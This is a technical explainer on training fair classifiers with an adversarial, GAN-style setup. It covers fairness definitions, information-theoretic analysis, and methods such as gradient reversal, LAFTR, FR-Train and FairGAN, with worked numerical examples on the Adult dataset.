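# Training fair classifiers with the generative adversarial network framework

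## Background: fair classification and generative adversarial networks

Adversarial fairness training trains a machine-learning classifier so that its predictions do not depend on a protected attribute, such as a person's sex or race. It is based on the generative adversarial network (GAN), a 2014 design in which two neural networks train against each other. One network, the generator, produces artificial samples such as images, and the other, the discriminator, estimates whether a sample is artificial or real. In the fairness version, a classifier replaces the generator, and the discriminator estimates the protected attribute from the classifier's output. If even the best possible discriminator does no better than chance, the output carries no information about the attribute.

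A lender might want to predict from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, without the prediction revealing the person's sex. The usual data for this task is the Adult dataset, 48,842 rows from a 1994 US Census Bureau survey, which Ronny Kohavi and Barry Becker donated to a public repository in 1996, according to *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022). Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that $50,000 was the 76th percentile of US incomes but the 89th among women, so most women in the data have the low-income label. They also found that fairness measurements change substantially when the threshold moves.

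In *A survey of bias in Machine Learning*, Besse, del Barrio and colleagues (2020) tested the obvious remedy of deleting the sex column. In their cleaned version of Adult, the share of women with high incomes is 0.36 times the share of men, and every classifier they trained with the sex column predicted an even lower ratio. When they removed the column and retrained logistic regression, a decision tree, and gradient boosting (which combines many small trees), neither the accuracy nor the ratio changed much.

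Deleting a sensitive attribute such as sex does not remove the information, because other columns also carry it. The Adult dataset has a "relationship" column whose values include "husband" and "wife", which *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) describes as near-perfect predictors of sex. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) points out that a person's address can also reveal a sensitive attribute in other datasets. Deleting the relationship column too would still leave occupation, weekly hours and other columns, and a model can combine several weak predictors into a strong one.

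Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness*, trained classifiers without the protected attribute as an input, then measured how well a second model could recover it from their internal representations. On the Adult dataset, the second model recovered sex with an AUROC of 0.93. (AUROC is the chance that a model ranks a random pair, here one man and one woman, in the right order; guessing gives 0.5.) The researchers had first removed half of the high-income women from the data, which strengthens the link between sex and income, so the AUROC on the original dataset is probably lower.

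The problem also occurs outside census data. *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) constructs an artificial example with only two inputs, a person's group and a noisy measurement whose average differs between the groups. A model without the group variable still uses the measurement to predict the label, and the measurement still contains some information about the group.

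### Three definitions of fairness

Write Y for the true label (1 for a high income), Ŷ for the predicted label and Z for the protected attribute. Demographic parity requires Ŷ to be independent of Z. With two groups and a yes-or-no prediction, that means equal rates of positive predictions:

P(Ŷ=1 | Z=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Z=1)

Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed two alternatives that take the true label into account. Equalized odds requires Ŷ to be independent of Z among people with the same true label:

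P(Ŷ=1 | Z=0, Y=y) = P(Ŷ=1 | Z=1, Y=y), for both y=0 and y=1

The case y=1 compares true positive rates, the share of actual high earners whom the classifier identifies. The case y=0 compares false positive rates, the share of low earners whom it wrongly labels as high earners. Equal opportunity is the weaker condition that keeps only the first comparison:

P(Ŷ=1 | Z=0, Y=1) = P(Ŷ=1 | Z=1, Y=1)

A classifier often violates more than one of these criteria at once. *Modeling Techniques for Machine Learning Fairness* (Wan, Zha and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an income classifier that makes positive predictions for 40% of women and 70% of men, with true positive rates of 50% and 86%. In the following hypothetical counts, the classifier satisfies one criterion but violates another.

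| True income and prediction | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| High income, predicted high | 15 | 30 |
| High income, predicted low | 5 | 10 |
| Low income, predicted high | 8 | 12 |
| Low income, predicted low | 72 | 48 |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

The classifier predicts a high income for 15 + 8 = 23 of the 100 women and 30 + 12 = 42 of the 100 men. The group gap, the difference between these rates, is 19 percentage points, so demographic parity fails. (Some authors report the ratio instead, here 0.55; the "80 percent rule" in US discrimination law sets a minimum of 0.8.) Equal opportunity holds, because the true positive rate is 15/20 = 75% for women and 30/40 = 75% for men. But the false positive rate is 8/80 = 10% for women and 12/60 = 20% for men, so equalized odds fails.

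Now suppose the classifier wrongly labels only 6 low-earning men instead of 12. Both false positive rates are then 10% and equalized odds holds, but the positive rates are 23% and 36%, so a gap of 13 points remains. Simple algebra accounts for it. Whenever equalized odds holds,

group gap = (true positive rate − false positive rate) × (difference in base rates)

where a group's base rate is the share of its members whose true label is positive. Here that is (0.75 − 0.10) × (0.40 − 0.20) = 0.13. The gap can vanish only if the base rates are equal or if the classifier is as likely to flag a low earner as a high earner, which makes it useless. On data with unequal base rates, then, anyone training a useful classifier has to choose between the two criteria.

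The conflict also occurs in practice. On Dutch census data with an artificially widened difference in base rates, Parikh and colleagues used a non-adversarial method to reduce the group gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but their measure of equalized-odds violation rose from 0.05 to 0.31, and the AUROC for the prediction task fell from 0.90 to 0.71.

Hardt and colleagues make two objections to demographic parity. It permits a lender to pick qualified applicants carefully in one group and fill the quota at random in the other. It also rules out the perfect classifier Ŷ = Y whenever base rates differ. Under parity, the error rates of the two groups must add up to at least the difference in base rates, which is 20 points in the table. This is because each group's positive rate can differ from its base rate by no more than its error rate, and both groups must have the same positive rate.

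A perfect classifier always satisfies equalized odds. The criterion's weakness is that it relies on accurate labels, and Pessach and Shmueli (2020) note that it assumes the recorded base rates did not come from a biased process. That is a large assumption in criminal justice, the setting that made the criterion well known. COMPAS, a commercial score for a defendant's risk of reoffending, had similar overall accuracy for Black and white defendants, but it wrongly predicted future crime about twice as often for Black defendants.

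The dataset behind that finding, also known as COMPAS, covers about 7,000 defendants arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014. Journalists at the US newsroom ProPublica assembled it in 2016 to study how well the score predicted later arrests. It is a questionable benchmark because *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports a mistake in the newsroom's data processing, and *WCLD* (2023) says that researchers often dispute the dataset's validity for fairness research.

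A classifier that gives everyone the same answer satisfies all three criteria, so training has to aim for accurate predictions as well as fairness. Most classifiers compute a continuous score and then apply a threshold to reach a decision. If the score is independent of Z, any decision made by applying the same threshold to everyone is too, but a decision can be independent of Z even when the score is not. For example, the same share of each group may score above the threshold, with one group's scores just above it and the other's far above. Anyone who sees the scores can then tell the groups apart.

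### Entropy and mutual information

Demographic parity and equalized odds are both statements of independence, and information theory supplies a number for how far a classifier is from satisfying them. It starts from the entropy of the protected attribute,

H(Z) = −Σ P(z) log P(z)

where the sum runs over the groups. Entropy measures how uncertain Z is before anyone sees a prediction. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit: a population split evenly between two groups has an entropy of 1 bit, and one with 99% of its members in a single group has about 0.08.

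Entropy is also the best possible result in a guessing task. Imagine a guesser who states a probability for each group and pays a penalty of −log of the probability given to the correct one. This penalty is the cross-entropy loss, which is also the usual training loss for classifiers. A guesser who knows only the group shares pays at least H(Z) on average. The conditional entropy H(Z|Ŷ) is the lowest average penalty for a guesser who sees the prediction as well. The difference is the mutual information,

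I(Z;Ŷ) = H(Z) − H(Z|Ŷ)

which is how much the prediction reveals about the group. It is never negative, and it is zero exactly when Ŷ and Z are independent, in other words under demographic parity. For equalized odds the guesser knows the true label from the start, and the quantity that must be zero is I(Z;Ŷ|Y) = H(Z|Y) − H(Z|Ŷ,Y).

For the table of 200 people, I(Z;Ŷ) is about 0.03 bits out of a possible 1, and I(Z;Ŷ|Y) is about 0.01. Both look negligible, although the gap between the groups is 19 points. Guessing "man" for every predicted high earner and "woman" for everyone else is right for 119 of the 200 people, or 59.5%, not much better than a coin flip. So a discriminator that performs close to chance does not by itself show that the group gap is small.

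### The original GAN game

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, were working on a different problem, which was to produce new samples that resemble the ones in a dataset. Their generator G is a neural network with parameters θ that turns random noise u into a sample G(u). The discriminator D, with parameters φ, takes a sample x and outputs the probability that x is real. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Write p(x) for the probability density of the real data and q(x) for the density of the generator's samples. The value function of the game is

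V(G,D) = E_p[log D(x)] + E_q[log(1 − D(x))]

where E_p is an average over real samples and E_q an average over generated ones. V is high when D gives real samples probabilities near 1 and generated samples probabilities near 0. Training changes D to raise V and changes G to lower it, which gives the minimax problem min_G max_D V(G,D). The game is zero-sum, since whatever one network gains the other loses. Its solution is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of networks in which neither can lower its own loss by changing alone.

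To find the equilibrium, hold the generator fixed and ask for the best discriminator. If D can be any function at all, its value can be chosen separately at each point x. The contribution of x to V is

p(x) log d + q(x) log(1 − d)

with d = D(x). Setting the derivative p(x)/d − q(x)/(1 − d) to zero gives

D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The discriminator's best output is 3/4 where real samples are three times as dense as generated ones, and 1/2 where the densities are equal.

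Next, put D* back into V to see what the generator is minimising. Let m = (p + q)/2 be the even mixture of the two distributions. Then D* = ½ · p/m and 1 − D* = ½ · q/m. Each of the two averages in V contributes log ½, and together these make −log 4. What is left is

V(G,D*) = −log 4 + KL(p‖m) + KL(q‖m)

Here KL(p‖m) = E_p[log(p/m)] is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Half the sum of the two KL terms is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, JSD(p‖q), so

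V(G,D*) = −log 4 + 2 JSD(p‖q)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise, so against the best discriminator, the generator does best by reproducing the real distribution exactly. D* is then 1/2 everywhere, and the value of the game, V, is −log 4, about −1.39 in natural logarithms. If real and generated samples never overlap, the divergence reaches its maximum of log 2 and V is 0.

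The same result can be stated in terms of mutual information. Let S be a fair coin flip that decides whether the discriminator receives a real sample or a generated one. JSD(p‖q) is then the mutual information between S and the sample. The best discriminator's average cross-entropy loss is H(S) minus this mutual information. At equilibrium the loss rises to H(S) = log 2, the lowest loss possible without seeing the sample. The generator is thus removing information about S from its samples, and the fairness version of the game replaces S with the protected attribute.

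### Training by alternating gradient steps

The derivation assumes a discriminator that is optimal for every generator. Training the discriminator to completion after each change in the generator would take too much computation and, on a finite dataset, lead to overfitting. Goodfellow and colleagues instead alternate between k discriminator steps and one generator step. For each discriminator step, they draw a small batch of real samples and a batch of noise, estimate V on them, and move φ a short way along the gradient, the direction in which V rises fastest. For the generator step, they draw new noise and move θ in the direction that lowers V. Their experiments used k = 1, which requires the least computation. As long as the generator changes slowly, the discriminator should stay close to its optimum. Goodfellow's later *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) describes a variant that updates both networks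 simultaneously, one step each, and recommends it as the protocol that worked best in practice at the time.

The 2014 paper proves convergence only for an idealised procedure. If the discriminator reaches its optimum at every step and small updates act directly on the density q, then q converges to p. The proof relies on V being convex (bowl-shaped) in q, so that moving downhill leads to the single lowest point. Real training instead adjusts the parameters θ of a neural network, and V is generally not convex in θ. According to the *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, no theoretical argument at that time showed whether such games should converge.

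Three problems are common in GAN training, and each takes a somewhat different form when a classifier replaces the generator. Oscillation occurs when each network's updates keep undoing the other's progress, so training never settles. Vanishing gradients occur when the discriminator classifies generated samples as fake with near certainty, because log(1 − D(x)) is then almost flat and gives the generator very little gradient to learn from. Mode collapse occurs when the generator maps many different noise inputs to the same output or a few similar ones, losing the variety of the real data.

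## How the generator is replaced by a classifier

Most parts of a GAN have a counterpart in adversarial fairness training, where a classifier takes the generator's place.

| Generative adversarial network | Adversarial fairness training |
|---|---|
| Random noise u | A person's features X |
| Generator G, parameters θ | Classifier f, parameters θ |
| Generated sample G(u) | Score f(X) |
| Coin flip S: real or generated | Protected attribute Z: which group |
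| Discriminator output: probability that the sample is real | Discriminator output: probability of each group |
| Fixed distribution of real data | No counterpart |
| No counterpart | True label Y and a prediction loss |
| Aim: generated samples distributed like real ones | Aim: accurate scores, distributed alike in every group |

Papers on fairness often call the classifier a predictor and the discriminator an adversary. Zhang and colleagues use both names and note that their adversary corresponds to a GAN's discriminator.

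### The classifier's objective

Two losses make up the new game, both of them cross-entropies. L_Y(θ) is the classifier's average loss in predicting the true label. L_Z(θ,φ) is the discriminator's average loss in predicting the protected attribute from the score, which depends on θ as well as φ because the classifier produces the scores. Training looks for the solution of

min over θ, max over φ of L_Y(θ) − λL_Z(θ,φ)

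φ appears only in the second term, which is subtracted, so maximising over φ means finding the discriminator with the lowest loss. The classifier is trained to keep its own loss low and the discriminator's loss high, and the fairness weight λ sets how much the second goal counts relative to the first.

This form comes from Louppe, Kagan and Cranmer (2016), in *Learning to Pivot with Adversarial Networks*. They worked on particle physics, where a classifier's output should not depend on experimental conditions that nobody knows exactly, but they point out that fairness poses the same problem. Their Z can also be continuous, like a person's age, in which case the discriminator outputs a probability density instead of one probability per group.

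With two groups of equal size, −L_Z is half the GAN's value function V, with one group's scores replacing the real samples and the other group's replacing the generated ones. The discriminator's task is therefore the same as in a GAN, but the classifier's task differs from the generator's in several ways.

### Structural differences from a GAN

In a GAN, the distribution of real data is fixed, and only the generated distribution moves towards it. A fair classifier has no fixed target because it scores both groups with the same parameters, so every update can move both distributions. Suppose the average score is 0.2 for women and 0.4 for men. The two distributions could meet at 0.2, at 0.4 or anywhere else, and the discriminator would do equally badly in every case, because its loss measures whether the groups' scores differ, not what the scores should be.

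The classifier learns from a prediction loss, L_Y, as well as from the discriminator, whereas a GAN has no prediction loss. A GAN's generator learns only through the discriminator's gradient, so if the discriminator is useless, the generator learns nothing and its images look like noise. If the discriminator in fairness training is useless, the classifier still learns from L_Y and becomes an ordinary classifier that is accurate but unfair. The discriminator's loss is high both in this case and when training succeeds, so that loss alone can't be used to tell them apart.

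Another difference from a GAN is that a classifier can satisfy the discriminator term perfectly by giving everyone the same score. In a GAN, mode collapse can occur if the generator trains too long without updates to the discriminator, as Goodfellow and colleagues warn, but a good discriminator soon penalises it because real images vary. Edwards and Storkey (2015) note in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary* that a constant output is a trivial solution to their version of the game unless other terms in the objective rule it out. In the objective above, only L_Y discourages constant predictions.

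How large λ can be before collapse pays off depends on the data. Take the earlier table of 200 people, and suppose the classifier uses only two scores: 0.69 for the people it predicts to have high incomes and 0.11 for everyone else, which are the actual shares of high earners among them. L_Y is then 0.63 bits, and the best discriminator's loss is 0.97 bits. A constant score of 0.3, the overall share of high earners, gives an L_Y of 0.88 bits and a discriminator loss of 1 bit. The objective is 0.63 − 0.97λ for the two-score classifier and 0.88 − λ for the constant one, so the constant wins once λ exceeds about 8. (Some third classifier may beat both.)

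### One training step

Louppe and colleagues train the two networks by alternating steps, much as in a GAN. One iteration goes as follows.

1. Draw a batch of people and compute their scores with the current classifier.
2. Hold θ fixed, and change φ to raise the average log-probability that the discriminator gives to each person's actual group. Repeat these two steps K times, with a new batch each time.
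3. Draw another batch, this time with the true labels, and compute the scores.
4. Hold φ fixed, and change θ to lower the average of two terms: the classifier's loss on the true label, and λ times the log-probability that the discriminator gives to the actual group.

Consider what the last step does to two high earners, a man and a woman, who both have a score of 0.8. Suppose that at this score the discriminator gives a 0.7 probability of "man", and that this probability rises with the score at a rate of 0.5 per unit. The objective's derivative with respect to the man's score is

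−1/0.8 + λ × 0.5/0.7 = −1.25 + 0.71λ

and for the woman's score it is

−1/0.8 − λ × 0.5/0.3 = −1.25 − 1.67λ

Gradient descent moves against the derivative. With λ = 1, the step pushes both scores up, as it should for high earners, but it pushes the woman's score more than five times as hard as the man's. With λ above 1.75, it pushes the man's score down, even though the correct label is 1. The actual changes also depend on everyone else in the batch, because the same parameters produce all the scores.

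Only the last two steps use the true labels, so the discriminator can also train on people whose labels are unknown when the goal is demographic parity. After training, making predictions requires only the classifier.

### Gradient reversal

A simpler procedure trains both networks at once. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (Ganin and Lempitsky, 2014) presents it for domain adaptation, in which a model learns from one source of labelled data and has to work on unlabelled data from another. Its discriminator estimates which source an example came from.

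Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which starts from the loss and passes gradients backwards through the layers. Ganin and Lempitsky insert a gradient reversal layer just before the discriminator. It returns its input unchanged on the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the backward pass. The layer has no trainable parameters. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) call it a "pseudo-function", because no function can both return its input unchanged and have a derivative of −1.

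In the fairness setting, the programmer can use standard software to minimise L_Y + L_Z. The discriminator's parameters come after the reversal layer and receive the ordinary gradient of L_Z, so the discriminator improves. The classifier's parameters come before the layer and receive the gradient of L_Y minus λ times the gradient of L_Z, as the minimax objective requires. Without the layer, the classifier would learn to make the groups easier to tell apart. With the layer, the discriminator gets only one update for each update of the classifier, whereas Louppe and colleagues can choose any K.

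*Small Data Challenges in Big Data Era* (2019), a survey of learning with few labels, notes that gradient reversal uses one shared network to process both sources. A classifier that scores both groups works the same way, and neither setup has a fixed target. The survey adds that gradient reversal optimises the true minimax objective and is therefore vulnerable to vanishing gradients. Goodfellow and colleagues addressed this problem in GANs by training the generator to maximise log D(G(u)) instead of minimising log(1 − D(G(u))), which gives much stronger gradients early in training. Plain gradient reversal cannot do this because it only flips the sign of the discriminator's gradient.

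### The projection term

Zhang and colleagues change the classifier's update in a different way. Write g for the gradient of L_Y with respect to θ, and h for the gradient of L_Z with respect to θ. Ordinary training moves θ against g − λh. Zhang and colleagues move it against

g − proj_h g − λh, where proj_h g = (g·h / h·h) h

The projection term, proj_h g, is the part of the prediction gradient g that lies along h, and it is zero if h is zero. Subtracting it from g leaves the part perpendicular to h.

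Suppose the classifier has only two parameters, so θ is a point on a map. East is the direction in which the discriminator's loss rises fastest, h is one unit long, and λ = 1. Suppose also that the prediction loss alone would move the point 3 units west and 4 north. The fairness term adds 1 unit east, so an ordinary step goes 2 west and 4 north. This step still makes the groups easier to tell apart, because moving west lowers the discriminator's loss. The projection term cancels the 3 units west, so the step becomes 1 east and 4 north. It still lowers the prediction loss, but by less than the ordinary step would.

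The formula removes the part of g along h, whether that part points the same way as h or the opposite way. If the step from the prediction loss were 3 units east and 4 north, an ordinary combined step would go 4 east and 4 north, improving both accuracy and fairness. The projected step would still be 1 east and 4 north. So the term also discards progress on fairness that would not have reduced accuracy.

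The projection term also changes where training can stop. An ordinary update stops where g = λh, because the two terms cancel. At that point, the projected update removes g entirely and still moves the classifier in the direction of h. With a fixed λ, it stops only where both gradients are zero, so it is not gradient descent on L_Y − λL_Z. Real training runs end after a limited number of steps, and λ still affects how far the classifier has moved by then. *FR-Train* (Roh, Lee and colleagues, 2020) omits the projection term from its method because the term made training less stable in the paper's experiments.

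### How the discriminator's input sets the fairness criterion

The discriminator's inputs determine the fairness criterion, such as demographic parity or equalized odds, because the objective itself does not specify one. Zhang and colleagues list three options for these inputs. The last column of the table below gives the best discriminator's loss when the score satisfies the criterion.

| Criterion | Discriminator's input | People included | Loss if satisfied |
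|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Score | Everyone | H(Z) |
| Equalized odds | Score and true label | Everyone | H(Z given Y) |
| Equal opportunity | Score | Only people with Y=1 | H(Z given Y=1) |

For equalized odds, the discriminator can infer something about the group from the true label alone. In the table of 200 people, 20 of the 60 high earners are women, compared with 80 of the 140 low earners. A discriminator given only the label therefore has a loss of 0.965 bits instead of 1. The classifier has no control over the true labels. It can only remove the information about the group that its score adds to them, which is what equalized odds requires. So a discriminator can do better than chance even when the classifier satisfies the criterion.

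The discriminator has to receive the continuous score because a small change in θ usually leaves every yes-or-no decision unchanged, so the decisions provide no useful gradient. GANs have the same difficulty with categorical data. But independence of the score is a stricter condition than independence of the decision, and a user may only care about the decision.

Zhang and colleagues therefore built a discriminator that can approximate the decision. It converts the score to log-odds, multiplies them by 1 + |c|, where c is a learned parameter, and converts the result back. If the multiplier is 10, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.98 and a score of 0.4 becomes 0.02. The discriminator can thus approximate a threshold at 0.5 while still passing a gradient to the classifier.

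### Score or internal representation

The discriminator can also take its input from an earlier stage of the computation. Edwards and Storkey use an encoder, a network that turns a person's features into a list of numbers called a representation. From this representation, a predictor estimates the label, a decoder approximately reconstructs the original features, and the discriminator estimates the protected attribute. The training loss is a weighted sum of the reconstruction error, the prediction error and the discriminator's success.

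LAFTR, the method in *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018), is for a data owner who sells representations to companies that will train their own classifiers. The owner cannot inspect those classifiers, and some buyers may not care about fairness or may even want to discriminate. Removing the protected attribute from the representation limits how much any buyer's classifier can discriminate.

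They measure the discriminator's success as the share of correct guesses in one group plus the share in the other, minus 1. Guessing at random scores 0 and perfect guessing scores 1. A discriminator could copy the answers of any yes-or-no classifier that uses the representation, guessing "man" for each predicted high earner and "woman" for everyone else. On the table of 200 people, this is right for 77% of the women and 42% of the men, so it scores 0.77 + 0.42 − 1 = 0.19, which equals the group gap. The best possible discriminator does at least this well, so its success is an upper limit on the group gap of any classifier built on the representation.

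LAFTR uses a continuous version of this measure as its training loss instead of cross-entropy, partly because it gives the groups equal weight whatever their sizes. If 99% of people belong to one group, H(Z) is only 0.08 bits, so with cross-entropy even a discriminator that identified everyone's group correctly would change the classifier's objective by 0.08λ.

Madras and colleagues argue for giving the discriminator the representation because this makes it strictly more powerful than one given only the predictions. They also observe that if the discriminator receives only yes-or-no predictions (and the true labels, for equalized odds), its best possible success equals the unfairness measure. Training against it is then equivalent to adding the group gap to the loss as a penalty, so a second network is unnecessary. A continuous score gives a discriminator more to detect, such as a difference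 in how the scores spread out above the threshold.

Louppe and colleagues take the opposite view. Their theoretical results need only the single number that the classifier outputs, and they say that making an intermediate representation independent of Z is possible but unnecessary. The two positions are compatible because one concerns the score and the other concerns the representation. If a lender uses only the final score, a discriminator on the score is enough, and a stricter test on the representation may remove information that the classifier could have used harmlessly. If other people will build their own classifiers on the representation, a fair score from one classifier doesn't guarantee that theirs will be fair. The stricter test can lose useful information here too. Madras and colleagues found it necessary to include a decoder when preparing representations for new tasks, because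 otherwise training would erase everything irrelevant to the original label.

### Origins of the design

The idea of training one network to defeat another's predictions is older than GANs. In 1991 Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced predictability minimization, in which an encoder turns each input into several code numbers. Predictors learn to guess each number from the others, and the encoder learns to make those guesses fail. If the encoder succeeds completely, the numbers are statistically independent. Adversarial fairness training is close to this method, with the protected attribute in place of the other code numbers. In one respect, predictability minimization is closer to fairness training than a GAN is, because it has no real samples to imitate.

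In *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity (1990)*, Schmidhuber (2019) argues that GANs are an application of another of his methods, in which one network searches for situations that a second network predicts badly. He also rejects a published claim that predictability minimization is not a minimax game. Schmidhuber is defending his own claim to have come first, but Edwards and Storkey independently credit his 1991 work as the first adversarial approach they know of.

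Work on adversarial fairness drew on domain-adversarial training, which dates from 2014, the same year as GANs, and trains a network to hide the source of the data. Edwards and Storkey trained the network to hide sex or race instead. Louppe and colleagues then moved the discriminator from the representation to the classifier's output, and Zhang and colleagues did the same for the standard fairness criteria. The classifier that replaces the generator therefore comes from the encoders used in domain adaptation, and the comparison with a generator was partly made afterwards.

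### FR-Train: a classifier with two discriminators

Roh and colleagues write of their method, FR-Train, "Unlike traditional GANs, the generator is a classifier". FR-Train addresses fairness together with data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the training data, for example by flipping labels. A fairness method may treat the corrupted labels as more bias to correct and lose accuracy as a result.

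FR-Train's fairness discriminator receives the classifier's prediction and estimates the person's group, as in the methods above. A second network, the robustness discriminator, receives a person's features, group and label. Some records come from the training data, with the classifier's prediction in place of the label, and the others come from a small validation set with clean labels. The robustness discriminator estimates which source each record came from, and the classifier learns to make predictions that look like clean labels.

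This brings back the part of a GAN that fairness training had lost. The validation set plays the role of the real data, the classifier's predictions play the role of generated samples, and the target stays fixed throughout training. The full objective is

min over the classifier of L₁ + λ₁L₂ + λ₂L₃

where L₁ is the prediction loss, L₂ measures the best fairness discriminator's success and L₃ the best robustness discriminator's. L₂ equals H(Z) minus the discriminator's cross-entropy loss. H(Z) is a constant, so adding λ₁L₂ has the same effect on the classifier as subtracting λL_Z. The robustness discriminator's output has a second use as a weight on each training example, so that records that look clean count for more in L₁ and L₂.

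The objectives of the two discriminators can conflict, because a classifier cannot satisfy demographic parity and match the clean labels perfectly when base rates differ between groups. In that case, λ₁ and λ₂ determine the compromise.

The method also depends on the clean labels being right. For their experiments on the Adult and COMPAS datasets, Roh and colleagues acted as if no clean labels existed and paid crowd workers to supply them. Each worker judged from a person's recorded features, on a scale of 1 to 4, whether that person earned at least $50,000 (Adult) or would reoffend (COMPAS). The researchers averaged up to 11 answers per person. The fixed target was therefore the crowd's opinion, which was about as accurate as a logistic regression model.

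### GANs that generate fair data

Other methods with similar names keep the generator. In *FairGAN*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2018) train a network that takes random noise and a group and produces an artificial record with features x and a label y. One discriminator tries to distinguish these records from real ones, and another tries to estimate the group from the generated x and y alone. The generator is trained to fool both, but these aims conflict, as in FR-Train, because the real data it imitates are unfair. Other people can then train classifiers on the synthetic dataset it produces.

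*Fairness GAN* (Sattigeri, Hoffman and colleagues, 2018) generates images together with an outcome, such as a face and a judgement of whether it is attractive. Unlike FairGAN, which removes information about the group from both the features and the label, it removes this information only from the outcome, and its training loss rewards images in which the group remains recognisable. Sattigeri and colleagues call their work the first application of GANs to algorithmic fairness, because the earlier adversarial methods "are not GANs with a real/fake discriminator component". By that definition, a method like Zhang and colleagues' is not a GAN, even though its discriminator plays the same mathematical role.

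Fair training data do not guarantee a fair classifier. *FairGAN+* (Xu, Yuan and colleagues, 2019), the FairGAN team's follow-up, notes this and adds that generating data alone cannot achieve equalized odds, which is a property of predictions. The new system trains a generator and a classifier together. It keeps FairGAN's two discriminators for the generated data and adds a third, which estimates the group from the classifier's predictions. For equalized odds, the third discriminator also receives the true label, as in Zhang and colleagues' design.

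## Theory: what the equilibrium guarantees

In GAN theory, one first finds the best discriminator for a fixed generator, then the generator that does best against it. The same approach works for a fair classifier. The best discriminator again measures mutual information, but the best classifier is harder to describe because it must also predict labels.

In this section, Ŷ is the classifier output that the discriminator receives, either a score or a yes-or-no decision. Logarithms are natural, so information is measured in nats (1 bit = log 2 ≈ 0.693 nats). The results hold for averages over a whole population and networks that can represent any function. They do not show whether gradient training finds the equilibrium.

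### The best discriminator

Hold the classifier fixed, and let D_z(ŷ) be the probability that the discriminator gives to group z when it receives output ŷ. Its average log-probability for the correct group is

−L_Z = Σ_z P(z) E[log D_z(Ŷ) | Z=z]

As in a GAN, the best discriminator can be worked out separately at each value of ŷ, which contributes

Σ_z P(z) P(ŷ|z) log D_z(ŷ)

The only constraint is that the probabilities add up to 1 over the groups. With a Lagrange multiplier ν for this constraint, the derivative with respect to D_z(ŷ) is zero when

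P(z) P(ŷ|z) / D_z(ŷ) = ν

So D_z(ŷ) is proportional to P(z)P(ŷ|z), and adding up over the groups gives ν = P(ŷ). The best discriminator is therefore

D*_z(ŷ) = P(z) P(ŷ|z) / P(ŷ) = P(z|ŷ)

This is Bayes' rule. The best discriminator reports the actual share of each group among the people who receive output ŷ.

Its average log-probability is −H(Z|Ŷ), by the definition of conditional entropy. Adding H(Z) gives the main theorem of Roh and colleagues:

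max over D of Σ_z P(z) E[log D_z(Ŷ) | Z=z] + H(Z) = I(Z;Ŷ)

Any other discriminator falls short of this maximum by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between P(z|ŷ) and its output. A weak discriminator can therefore only underestimate the mutual information.

Kairouz, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Fair Universal Representations using Adversarial Models*, derived the same result for a larger family of discriminator losses that includes cross-entropy. They state that the whole family enforces demographic parity, but the loss at one end, which counts only wrong guesses, is an exception when the groups differ in size. Under this loss, the best discriminator guesses the most likely group given the prediction. Suppose that 80% of people are men, and that the classifier makes positive predictions for 60% of men and 30% of women. Men are the majority among both the positive and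 the negative predictions, so the best guess is always "man". That guess is right 80% of the time, as often as without the prediction, so the discriminator's accuracy does not reflect the 30-point gap. Cross-entropy does reflect it, because the probability of "man" changes with the prediction.

### The link to the Jensen–Shannon divergence

Mutual information can also be written as an average distance between each group's outputs and everyone's:

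I(Z;Ŷ) = Σ_z P(z) KL(P(ŷ|z) ‖ P(ŷ))

With two groups of equal size, P(ŷ) is the average of the two groups' distributions, and the right-hand side is their Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD). The best discriminator's value is then −L_Z = −log 2 + JSD, which is half the GAN result, −log 4 + 2 JSD. With more groups, or groups of different sizes, the right-hand side is a weighted version of this divergence, which is still zero only when every group has the same distribution.

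*FairITR* (2026), a method for learning rules that assign people to one of several treatments, follows Goodfellow and colleagues' GAN proof almost word for word, replacing real and generated samples with the two groups' internal representations. It averages the discriminator's loss over each group separately, so both groups count equally whatever their sizes, and the proof yields the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence.

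For equalized odds, the same calculation, done separately for each label y, gives the best discriminator P(z|ŷ,y), and Roh and colleagues prove that

max over D of E[log D_Z(Ŷ,Y)] + H(Z|Y) = I(Z;Ŷ|Y)

where D_Z is the probability given to the person's actual group. Restricting the average to people with Y=1 gives the version for equal opportunity.

### How much information a gap contains

Suppose two equal groups have positive rates of 0.6 and 0.3, and the discriminator receives only the decision. Among people with a positive prediction, the first group's share is 0.6/0.9, or 67%. Among the others it is 0.4/1.1, or 36%. Write h(p) = −p log p − (1−p) log(1−p) for the entropy of a yes-or-no outcome with probability p. The mutual information is

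h(0.45) − ½[h(0.6) + h(0.3)] = 0.688 − 0.642 ≈ 0.046 nats

out of a possible 0.693. A gap of 30 percentage points therefore lowers the discriminator's loss by less than 7%.

For small gaps there is a simple approximation. Let the positive rates be p + δ/2 and p − δ/2. The first-order changes in entropy cancel, and the second derivative of h is −1/(p(1−p)), so

I(Z;Ŷ) ≈ δ² / (8p(1−p))

The information falls with the square of the gap. Here are some values for p = 0.45.

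| Group gap δ | Information (nats) | Best discriminator's loss | Its share of correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.046 | 0.647 | 65% |
| 0.10 | 0.0051 | 0.688 | 55% |
| 0.05 | 0.0013 | 0.692 | 52.5% |
| 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 50% |

A loss of 0.688 looks like chance on a training plot, yet it is compatible with a gap of 10 points.

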